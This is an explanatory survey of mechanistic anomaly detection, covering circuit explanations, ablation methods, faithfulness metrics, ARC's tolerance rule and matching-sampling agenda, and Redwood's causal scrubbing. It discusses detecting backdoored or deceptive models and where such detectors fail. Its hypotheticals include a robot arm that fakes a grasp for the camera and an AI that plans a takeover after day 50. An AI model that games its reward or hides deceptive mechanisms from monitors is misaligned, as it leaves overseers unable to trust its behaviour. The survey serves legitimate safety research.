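# How incomplete circuit explanations limit the detection of anomalous mechanisms in neural networks

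## Circuits, explanations of behaviour, and anomalous mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection methods monitor a neural network and flag an input when the network produces its output through an internal mechanism that it does not use on ordinary inputs, even if the output looks normal. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, and draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. One way to build a detector is to identify which parts produce the normal behaviour, then flag inputs that do not fit that explanation. Such explanations are rarely complete, which affects how a flagged input should be interpreted.

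ARC founder Paul Christiano introduced the problem in 2022 with a thought experiment in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents.) A diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what several cameras will see there over the next hour. In all the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Now suppose a robber plans to swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. A good enough model predicts the swap and still predicts the same picture as before. It ordinarily predicts that picture because a stable arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light in the same way, but in the heist it does so because the robber has built an object to match. The predicted pixels are the same for both reasons, so nobody can tell from them which one applies.

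Christiano proposes finding the normal reason on data without tampering, and then testing whether that reason still applies on each new input. A mechanism can be anomalous in this sense and still be harmless. If the training data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, then a defence that actually stops a thief is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and a detector might well flag it.

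### The detection task

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes the task in terms of a function f, usually a trained neural network, and two distributions of inputs. On the trusted distribution, the behaviour of f is assumed to be normal. The detector must classify each input from the untrusted distribution as normal or anomalous. Its developers may see some untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels, since labels would make this an ordinary supervised learning problem.

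In ARC's quantitative version, f returns a single number, such as how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond, and this number varies around its average E[f] over the trusted inputs. For a new input x\*, ARC asks how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary on the trusted inputs, and how much comes from something new.

Neither version defines "reason" or "mechanism". Jenner concedes that no generally accepted definition exists, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters get around this by planting the anomaly themselves. They most often use a backdoor, training a network to behave normally except when a trigger appears in the input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because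 it has picked up the features of an airplane or because someone has put a small checkerboard pattern in the picture. The experimenter knows which mechanism produced the answer, even though the answer is the same in both cases.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but an unusual input doesn't always trigger an unusual mechanism. A photograph of an airplane taken upside down at dusk may look like nothing in the trusted set, yet the classifier may still recognise wings and a tail in the usual way. A network can also process an ordinary-looking input through an unfamiliar mechanism. ARC gives the example of a language model that answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. If the model answered yes on every trusted input because it evaluated the first proposition as true, then a yes based on the second is mechanistically new, even though the question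 resembles the others.

The response to a flag depends on how the detector is used. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) consider using a detector to flag suspect training signals so that people can investigate or discard them.

### Circuits and ablation

Researchers usually describe a network as a graph. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the nodes are typically attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The edges represent the flow of information between nodes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a set of these nodes and edges. A researcher who proposes a circuit claims that this subset of the network carries out a given behaviour.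 A circuit is therefore one kind of explanation, if an explanation is any claim about which mechanisms produce a behaviour on a set of inputs.

The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this on and steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" to the output.

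To detect anomalous mechanisms, it is enough to know which heads are in the circuit, without knowing what each one does.

To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning that they replace its activation (the numbers it passes on) with something uninformative and look at what happens to the output. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant and zero is an arbitrary value to give them.
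- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over some reference inputs. It erases whatever varies among those inputs and keeps whatever they have in common.
- Resampling ablation substitutes the component's activation on another input, drawn at random.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a method for testing explanations, argues for resampling activations. When people say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information about the particular input that the task needs, rather than that the network would run just as well without the component. Resampling tests the first claim directly, because the activations keep their usual range and lose only their connection to the current input.

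*Causal Scrubbing* gives a toy example in its appendix where the choice of ablation method determines whether a module appears important. A network with three modules is trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts of the network off. It normally relies on modules 1 and 2, but when module 2 outputs zero, module 3 replaces it and does almost as well. Zero ablation of module 2 therefore activates module 3, and module 2 appears unimportant. Resampling instead replaces module 2's output with its output on a different input, so module 3 stays inactive and performance drops.

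The reference inputs also matter. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, and detecting that repetition is half of the task.

Choices like these can change the result considerably. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that small, reasonable-seeming changes in method often lead to significantly different scores for a circuit. A model can also have more than one circuit for the same task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five language models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but the tests gave no reliable evidence that they computed different things. A detector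 built on one such circuit could therefore flag another as a new mechanism even when both compute the same thing.

### Faithfulness, completeness and coverage

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full network's output. Mueller and colleagues write it as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

Here m is a score for the behaviour, and "empty" is the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full network's score. Wang and colleagues instead use the difference between the circuit's m and the full network's. Their m is the gap between the scores the model gives the two names, which averages 3.56 for the full GPT-2 small. The circuit comes within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full performance.

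Mueller and colleagues try to clear up an ambiguity in the term. Some researchers want the components that help with the task, so a higher score is always better. Others want every component that has an effect, including those that push against the right answer, such as a few heads in GPT-2 small, so the target is exactly 1. Anomaly detection requires the second approach because it needs an account of what the network normally does, whether or not it helps with the task.

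A faithful circuit can still omit components that the network uses. Suppose that a network runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers "yes" if either of them fires. Either circuit alone reproduces the network's output perfectly but contains only half of the components involved. A circuit is complete if it includes every component the network uses for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full network, then comparing the two. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by about the same amount for any choice of K. In the example, removing the known circuit leaves no components in the explanation, while the network still produces the same output through the second circuit.

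Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name to the output, the score fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Removing randomly chosen sets K from both the circuit and the network then produced little difference between their scores, but a search for the most damaging K still found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. The circuit was therefore badly incomplete under the hardest test they tried, despite being 87% faithful.

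Many results come as loss recovered, which applies to any behaviour that has a loss (the penalty for wrong predictions that training drives down):

loss recovered = (random loss − ablated loss) / (random loss − model loss)

The random loss is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, so that they no longer match. Suppose the random loss is 4.0, the intact network's loss is 1.0, and the loss with everything outside the circuit ablated is 1.6. Then loss recovered is (4.0 − 1.6) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8, or 80%. Loss recovered can be below zero or above 100%, and the *Causal Scrubbing* appendix warns that it means little as a fraction and is useful mainly for comparison.

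The share of loss recovered is also an average over inputs, but a detector has to judge inputs one at a time. A circuit that recovers 90% of the loss might be slightly off on every input, or it might be perfect on nine inputs in ten and no better than shuffled answers on the tenth (if the inputs are about equally hard, the formula gives 90% here too). A detector can allow for a small error that is present on every input, but in the second case it will probably raise an alarm on one normal input in ten. Coverage, the share of normal behaviour that an explanation accounts for, can therefore be a share of loss or a share of inputs, and the two can differ. The remainder is the normal behaviour that the explanation doesn't cover.

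### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. A false alarm is a normal input that it flags, and a miss is an anomalous input that it does not flag. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs flagged, and the detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs flagged. In writing on causal scrubbing, a "false positive" is a wrong explanation that passes the test, not a false alarm.

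If four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two anomalies score 4 and 7, a threshold of 3.5 catches both anomalies but also flags one of the four normal inputs. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarm but misses one of the anomalies. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal input. Here the anomaly scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

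The choice of normal inputs affects this comparison. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. The detector learns what is normal only from Alice's easy questions, then has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. A detector that reacted only to difficulty would flag both groups and score near 0.5.

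A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable if anomalies are rare. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about a hundred false alarms for every anomaly.

### What a departure from a circuit means

Turning a circuit into a detector is simple in principle. For each new input, the detector ablates everything outside the circuit, using activations from trusted inputs, and compares the result with the intact network's output. If the two agree, the circuit is sufficient for that input, but if they differ widely, something outside the circuit contributed to the output and the detector flags the input.

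But researchers who propose a circuit claim both that the behaviour works in this way and that the rest of the network does not matter for it. A departure from the circuit shows that this claim fails for the input, which can happen for two reasons. The network may have used a mechanism that never operates on trusted inputs, which is what the detector is meant to find. Or the claim may have been wrong from the start, and the network used an ordinary component that the researchers had left out. In the earlier example of a network with two parallel circuits, the undiscovered circuit might be the only one that fires on one normal input in fifty. The detector would flag that input, and its score might look no different from that of an input that triggers a backdoor.

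Researchers have taken three positions on how much of normal behaviour an explanation must cover before a departure from it is informative. ARC wants the explanation to account for everything up to a small tolerance, which Christiano ties to how often bad mechanisms could occur in the trusted data. Others accept a partial explanation, as long as the remainder is noise and hides no further mechanism. Some use no explanation at all. Keenan and colleagues, for example, perturb the network's weights slightly and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted ones.

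## The view that the explanation must cover almost all normal behaviour

ARC wants an explanation of the model's normal behaviour because just looking for unusual activations can fail. *Heuristic Arguments* (Eric Neyman, 2023) begins with a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera would expose this trick, but a capable enough AI might find gaps in any set of cameras, and observers could then no longer tell success from deception by the results. Neyman, a researcher at ARC, still expects the model's activations to differ between the two cases because its computations probably differ.

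The obvious detector records the activations on trusted inputs and flags any new input whose activations lie far from them. Neyman has two complaints about it. In its naive form, it gives every direction in activation space (the space with one axis per activation) the same weight, although some directions affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It could therefore raise a false alarm when an activation that no later layer uses moves far outside its usual range, and miss a small shift in an activation that determines the output.

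The other complaint is that an anomaly may not be a linear function of the activations. Suppose that three activations are each +1 or −1, and that their product is always +1 on trusted inputs. That allows four patterns: (+,+,+), (+,−,−), (−,+,−) and (−,−,+). If these are equally common, each activation is positive half the time and no two are correlated. An input with the pattern (−,−,−) has a product of −1, which never happens on trusted inputs, but a detector that uses only averages and pairwise correlations gives it the same score as a normal input. To catch it, the detector would have to monitor the product, and a large network has too many possible products to monitor them all.

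An explanation would narrow the search. Neyman proposes finding the features, such as a product of three activations, that cause the model to do well on trusted inputs. The detector would then use only those features to predict the model's reward on a new input where the reward is high. If they don't predict the high reward, the detector would flag the input.

Mark Xu, also of ARC, described what such an explanation might contain in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. Filan imagined an AI that checks the date each day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. Suppose training stops at day 40. Xu answered that any explanation of why this AI behaves well in training has to include the step "this check always comes out the same way". On day 50 that step is false, so a detector can flag the input without knowing what the AI is about to do. But this only works if the explanation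 includes the check. An explanation that cited only the AI's helpful habits would have no step that fails on day 50.

### Christiano's tolerance rule

An explanation that includes everything can also cover anomalous behaviour. A model may have many reasons for predicting that the diamond will appear on camera, and some of them may be bad. Even if no trusted input involves tampering, tampering has some probability under the distribution that the inputs came from. Christiano therefore expects the best explanation of the diamond's appearance to include tampering alongside the legitimate reasons. A detector that only checked whether the explanation as a whole accounts for a new input would miss a heist.

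His solution doesn't require anyone to know which reasons are bad. In the simplest case there are N disjoint reasons, which occur with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, so the diamond appears safe with probability p₁ + … + p_N. The rule then has four steps:

1. Choose a constant ε that is larger than the share of the effect due to bad reasons on the trusted inputs.
2. Call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect, meaning that the p_k in S add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).
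3. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, work out what fraction of the effect each plausibly good set explains.
4. Give the input the smallest of these fractions as its score, and treat a low score as a sign of an abnormal reason.

Since the bad reasons account for less than ε, the set containing exactly the good reasons must be one of the plausibly good sets. Nobody knows which one, but the smallest fraction over all these sets can't be larger than the fraction for the correct one. The score therefore never overstates how much of the effect is due to good reasons.

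Suppose the diamond appears safe on 1,000 trusted inputs, for the five reasons in the table. With ε = 1%, a plausibly good set has to explain at least 990 of them, so the reasons it leaves out can cover at most ten inputs. Only the set of all five reasons and the set of the first four qualify.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Trusted inputs | ε = 0.2% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
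| 1. Nobody comes near the vault | 600 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. Someone finds the door locked and leaves | 250 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3. A guard stops a thief | 100 | pass | pass | pass |
| 4. A thief gets in but can't open the case | 46 | pass | pass | flag |
| 5. Someone tampers with the camera | 4 | pass | flag | flag |

If someone has tampered with the camera on a new input, the full set of five reasons explains the input completely, but the set of four explains none of it, so the score is 0 and the detector flags the input. If a guard has stopped a thief instead, both sets explain the input and the score is 1. If reason 1 accounts for 70% of the effect on an input and reason 5 for the other 30%, the score is 0.7.

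The other columns show the results when ε is too small or too large. At 0.2%, a set can leave out only two inputs, so every plausibly good set has to include the four cases of tampering, and the detector doesn't flag tampering. At 5%, a set can leave out reason 4 as well, so the detector flags a harmless event. The rule therefore works as intended when ε is above the total share of the bad reasons and below the share of each good reason.

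The required coverage depends on ε. In the example, coverage is a share of inputs, and the explanation must cover 99% of them. If researchers had found only the first three reasons, which cover 95%, no set of reasons would reach 99%, and there would be nothing to take a minimum over. They could raise ε to 5%, but the detector would then flag reason 4 along with the tampering. A merely good explanation is therefore not enough for ARC. The unexplained part must be no larger than ε, and ε must be small because tampering is supposed to be rare.

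Choosing ε is partly a matter of judgement. Successful tampering is assumed to look normal, so developers can't count the cases in their data and have to rely on how carefully they collected that data. Xu told Filan that if a million trusted inputs are all clean, the model can't misbehave at a rate much above one in a million on inputs of the same kind. A detector could then flag every mechanism absent from the trusted set, and its false alarm rate would also be around one in a million. This reasoning doesn't hold for new kinds of input, because a harmless response to a new situation can also use a new mechanism.

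### A billion reasons

Christiano gives a case where the rule fails even on familiar inputs. Let ε be one in a billion, and suppose the diamond's appearance depends on a billion equally important reasons, perhaps a billion different kinds of object permanence. On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of object permanence type 79927168. That type accounts for only a billionth of the effect, so a plausibly good set can leave it out, and the rule can't distinguish it from tampering. The same is true of every other type, so if each input depends on just one type, the detector will flag every input.

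This also limits Xu's estimate of the false alarm rate. A single mechanism that never appeared in a million inputs must be rare, but many rare mechanisms can together affect a large share of inputs. If there were a billion equally likely mechanisms, a million trusted inputs would cover at most a thousandth of them, and almost every new input would involve one that the developers had never seen.

Christiano considers false alarms on familiar inputs mild and manageable, and suggests two remedies. Developers can make ε smaller, though the explanation then has to cover even more of the effect. Or they can ask the AI for a distribution of plans whose reasons occur in roughly their normal proportions. If they judge the plans together, leaving out one reason in a billion hardly changes the score.

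Real explanations rarely split into separate reasons with probabilities that add up, so for the general case Christiano defines a sub-explanation, which keeps some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignores the rest. In his examples, the mechanisms are links in a causal graph, such as the link from "no one steals the diamond" to "the diamond is safe". A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted inputs. A new input's score is again the lowest it gets under any plausibly good sub-explanation.

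Christiano warns that choosing a sub-explanation has to resemble picking terms from a sum, not training a classifier that can sort individual cases into good and bad arbitrarily. A classifier with that much freedom could accept all the trusted inputs and still reject any new one, and since the rule takes the minimum, the detector would flag every new input. Removing a real mechanism, by contrast, also makes the explanation worse on every trusted input that depends on it, which limits the number of plausibly good sub-explanations. He doesn't specify which sub-explanations to allow, and the rule depends heavily on that choice.

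### Heuristic arguments

The rule assumes that somebody already has the explanation. ARC needs a mechanistic explanation, which derives the model's predictions from its weights and the properties of its inputs. What ARC calls a teleological explanation would be that the model predicts a stable diamond because its training rewarded accurate predictions and diamonds tend to stay where they are. That explanation can't help detect a heist, because it applies equally well when the robber swaps in a fake.

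A proof would be ideal, but Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complicated simulation of physics gives rise to object permanence. ARC turned instead to heuristic arguments, which it described in the 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. For example, suppose two gates in a circuit each fire half the time. The first estimate is that they fire together 25% of the time. If someone then points out that both gates copy the same input bit, the estimate rises to 50%. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by a better one.

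Covariance propagation is one way to estimate the averages and covariances of a neural network's activations layer by layer. It treats the activations in each layer as if they were normally distributed, and uses their averages and covariances to estimate those of the next layer. In 2022 ARC was trying to detect backdoors in the special case where this method accurately predicts how much the model's output varies on the training set.

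ARC also considered causal scrubbing a plausible substitute for heuristic arguments, and expected it to run into similar difficulties. The explanation could then be a circuit together with a claim about what its parts compute, and a sub-explanation could keep or drop individual nodes and edges. The full explanation would still have to cover almost all normal behaviour.

### What could fail

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three challenges: defining what an explanation is, finding specific enough explanations of important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case of a behaviour is due to a given explanation. ARC had some intuition for why the first and third should be possible. It had no simple reason to think that anyone could find the explanations efficiently, and called this second challenge the natural candidate for the main technical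 risk. Christiano wrote that there was a good chance nobody could do it, by this plan or any other.

He was still optimistic. ARC had some ideas for finding explanations, such as learning features and working backwards from them through the model. The cases where those ideas failed seemed so hard that no other approach to eliciting a model's knowledge would work either. And if finding explanations were the only remaining obstacle, ARC would have reduced a confusing philosophical problem to an algorithmic one.

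David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, is much more pessimistic. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a simplified problem that ARC often uses because it makes clear what an anomaly is. A slow model T is trustworthy, while a faster model U has learned to give the same answers but might be deceptive. The detector has to flag when U's answer differs from the one T would give, without running T. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T searches through every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match U's activations to the steps of T's search, which an explanation of their agreement would seem to need. Matolcsi's more basic worry is that nobody at ARC knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like.

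Another objection, which Matolcsi raises in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), is that some of what a language model does has no deeper explanation. For example, the model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write. ARC would have to accept such facts without explaining them. It would then need a reason not to accept "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" in the same way, since accepting a fact like that unexplained could mean missing deception.

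ARC has since made its position more demanding. In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that it used to regard some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as inexplicable. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. If a chess model is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC wants to derive that figure from the model's workings, more accurately than it could by playing out games. ARC accepts unexplained facts only when they describe data from an unknown source, and it prefers the simplest facts that are sufficient. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough to accept. The claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would have to derive it.

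For a network with a trillion parameters, the researcher hopes for a single explanation that also has about a trillion parameters. It would capture everything the network has learned and leave unstructured details to be calculated when somebody asks about them. Circuit researchers attempt much less when they look for the few components behind one behaviour. Explaining everything avoids the problem of deciding what to include for a chess program or a Python interpreter, but for a model trained on human writing, ARC still has to separate facts about the data from facts about the model.

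### Matching sampling

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a testable goal, which is to estimate a network's average output by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). The motivation is to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

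ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a good enough explanation always exists. Averaging a network's output over s random inputs gives an expected squared error of Var/s, where Var is the variance of the output. An estimator given a suitable explanation, not much larger than the network, should do at least as well in about the same computing time. In ARC's first formulation, the explanation could contain the answer, so ARC now requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

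The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Suppose it starts with only a crude argument that the network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because the argument gives no structural reason for the remaining inputs to behave like the ones tested. ARC thinks the network's consistency must have an explanation, but the estimate can't rely on that assumption. Forty days of good behaviour from Filan's imaginary AI would be similarly weak evidence about day 50.

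This work gives ARC a test of whether an explanation is complete. If the estimator does worse than sampling even when given the explanation, ARC concludes that the explanation leaves out some of the network's structure. Unlike a faithfulness score, this test doesn't depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network.

The test can miss a rare mechanism when the computing budget is small. Suppose a backdoor operates on one input in a million and an explanation omits it, so the estimator puts its frequency at zero. The estimator's squared error is 10⁻¹², whereas averaging s samples gives an error of about 10⁻⁶/s, so the estimator beats sampling until s reaches a million. ARC requires its estimators to match sampling at every budget, so this one eventually fails, but researchers have to compare it with a very large number of samples to detect such a small omission.

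ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for wide networks with random weights and shows, in theory and in experiments, that it is substantially more efficient than sampling. The method tracks averages, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) announces a public contest to improve on ARC's algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

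A random network has no learned mechanisms to explain, so these results don't show that anyone can explain a trained one. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Mike Winer of ARC says in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimator. He would regard continued failure to find one as a serious warning sign.

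ARC plans to build the explanation while the network is training, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself. Winer's argument for doing this comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. In the worst case, a network's weights could be scrambled like this and analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but researchers who had watched each piece of structure form would not have to unscramble anything.

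Winer, who doesn't speak for all of ARC, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer can't say how it would work, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still expects explanations to help developers distinguish between different causes of good behaviour. He has spent little time on this use recently because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. He thinks every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its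 researchers obsolete.

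## The view that a partial explanation is enough if the remainder is noise

Some of a network's behavior may have no mechanism worth finding. An explanation could leave that behavior out and still support a detector, provided that the omitted part is noise. The most developed version of this idea comes from causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations.

In causal scrubbing, researchers first state what information each part of the network carries. They then replace the part's activation with its activation on another input for which that information is the same. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al.) gives the example of a component that supposedly checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If that is all it does, its activation on an input starting with 8 should work just as well on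 an input starting with 5. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their activations from any input. The explanation passes if the average loss stays about the same after all these swaps.

### Resampling the error term

A single neuron often carries several unrelated pieces of information, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies why this happens. A network with more variables to represent than neurons can leave out the less important variables, or it can represent several in the same neuron, which causes some interference between them. Sharing is worthwhile when the variables are usually zero, because they then rarely interfere.

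Chan and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two variables and one neuron. The network has to compute y = ax₁² + bx₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Its output is ỹ = (cx₁ + dx₂)² + e, and training chooses c, d and e to minimise the squared error. Multiplying out the square gives

ỹ = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂ + e

The x₁² and x₂² terms do what the task requires. The x₁x₂ term is interference, which is unavoidable when one neuron serves both variables. Chan and colleagues attribute the network's performance to the two squared terms, make no claim about the interference, and resample it.

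To put numbers on this, let a = b = 1, and let each variable be 0 on eight inputs in nine and otherwise +3 or −3 with equal probability. A neuron that handles only x₁ has an average loss of 8, even if it guesses the average of x₂² every time. With c = d = 1 and e = 0, the only error is 2x₁x₂, which is zero unless both variables are non-zero. That happens on one input in 81. The right answer is then 18, but the network outputs either 36 or 0, for a squared error of 324. The average loss is 324/81 = 4, so sharing the neuron halves the loss. (The best values of c and d are slightly smaller, about 0.89, and bring it down to 3.2.)

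Causal scrubbing keeps x₁² + x₂² from the current input and takes 2x₁x₂ from a random one. An error of 18 still occurs on one input in 81, usually a different one from before, so the average loss is still 4. The explanation therefore recovers 100% of the loss without predicting which inputs the network gets wrong.

This works only if the error is unstructured. Suppose another part of the network has learned to subtract x₁x₂, which cancels half of the interference and reduces the average loss to 1. If researchers overlook the connection and resample the two terms separately, the correction no longer matches the error, and the average loss rises to 4 + 1 = 5. The explanation then fails, so the researchers learn that they have missed something.

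But if they resample both terms together as a single error, the loss stays at 1 and they never discover the correction. Redwood considers joint and separate resampling both reasonable, as tests of subtly different claims. Separate resampling tests the more specific one. For a detector, this means that the remainder as a whole can be noise even when two mechanisms inside it are working together.

Redwood argues that an explanation with an error term still rules something out if it passes causal scrubbing. If the network were exploiting some unnoticed relationship between x₁ and x₂, resampling would generally disrupt it and change the loss, although a wrong explanation can sometimes pass too. These explanations are not short. In a real network, each feature needs its own copy of the neurons that compute it, so the explanation is about as large as the network would be if each neuron helped compute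 only one feature. Researchers also have to find those features first, because causal scrubbing only tests a proposed division into features.

Researchers can treat any approximation in the same way, by writing an activation as their prediction plus a residual and resampling the residual. Sparse autoencoders, for example, approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the autoencoders failed to reproduce 1–15% of the variance in the activations. The researchers added the missing part to their circuits as separate error components, so that they could measure how much it contributed to a behaviour instead of assuming it was noise.

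That is a sensible way to study a circuit, but it could cause a detector to miss anomalies. If the error components keep their activations from the current input, an anomaly that runs through them will affect the circuit and the full network alike, so the detector will register no difference between the two. Resampling the error would expose the anomaly, but it would also cause a false alarm whenever the error matters on a normal input.

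### Why Redwood scores the average

Redwood required an explanation to reproduce only the network's average loss, because requiring it to reproduce the whole distribution of outputs would have forced researchers to explain noise. For example, a network with random weights does nothing interesting, but it still gives a particular output for every input, and researchers would have to explain all of those outputs.

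A reader of the causal scrubbing appendix objected that the average loss can stay the same even when a network's behaviour changes a lot. Suppose a network has learned sin(x), and researchers score it on data where the right answer is always 0. If scrubbing turned its output into cos(x), the mean squared error over a full cycle would be the same. The explanation would recover 100% of the loss, even though the scrubbed network computes a different function. The reader proposed also measuring how far the scrubbed outputs are from the original ones.

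One of the method's developers replied that researchers who want to know why the network computes sin(x) should score its distance from sin(x). Matching outputs wouldn't guarantee a complete explanation either. A network might compute sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), using two components that produce the behaviour and one that suppresses it. A circuit with only one of the producing components would match every output but omit the other two components. The developer conceded that comparing outputs would rule out more wrong explanations, but considered the need to explain noise the biggest drawback.

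For anomaly detection, the reader's proposal is closer to what is needed, because a detector can't average out the noise. In the two-variable example, the explanation is perfect on average but off by 18 on one normal input in 81.

### Finding mechanisms without describing them

Researchers can make the task smaller by leaving noise unexplained. They can also skip the slow work of interpreting each mechanism. If a mechanism is never active on trusted inputs, a detector can flag an input that activates it, even if no one knows what the mechanism does. Researchers would still have to split the network into mechanisms.

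Chan and colleagues suggest a similar use for explanations that nobody can understand. Developers might be able to search for explanations of why a weak model they trust and a strong model they don't trust take similar actions. The structure of those explanations alone might then be enough to tell whether the strong model is being deceptive.

However, the split has to be into mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders and other dictionary methods identify which features are active, meaning what the network represents at some point in its computation, but they don't directly identify which mechanisms are active. An "airplane" feature looks the same whether wings or a backdoor trigger activated it. A detector might still find a difference in other features, but there may not be one. It could also wrongly flag an input when an unfamiliar feature passes through a mechanism that the network uses all the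 time.

Parameter decomposition is meant to find the mechanisms themselves. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits that vector into components that add up to the original, with the aim that only a few components are necessary and sufficient to compute the output on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the components needed for an input as containing all the mechanisms the network uses on it, which is the list a detector would need. The components account for all the weights, but those that seem inactive on an input may still affect the output slightly.

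These methods have developed quickly. An early version recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks only if researchers chose its settings within a very narrow range. One setting was the number of components active on each input, which is normally unknown for a real network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that avoids this problem and tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed weights in Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, and recovered mechanisms behind the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small.

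Cao and colleagues point out that the same weights can be decomposed in more than one way. They narrow the choice by tying each component to the features it reads or writes. The choice matters for detection because an input could appear to use a new mechanism under one valid decomposition but not under another.

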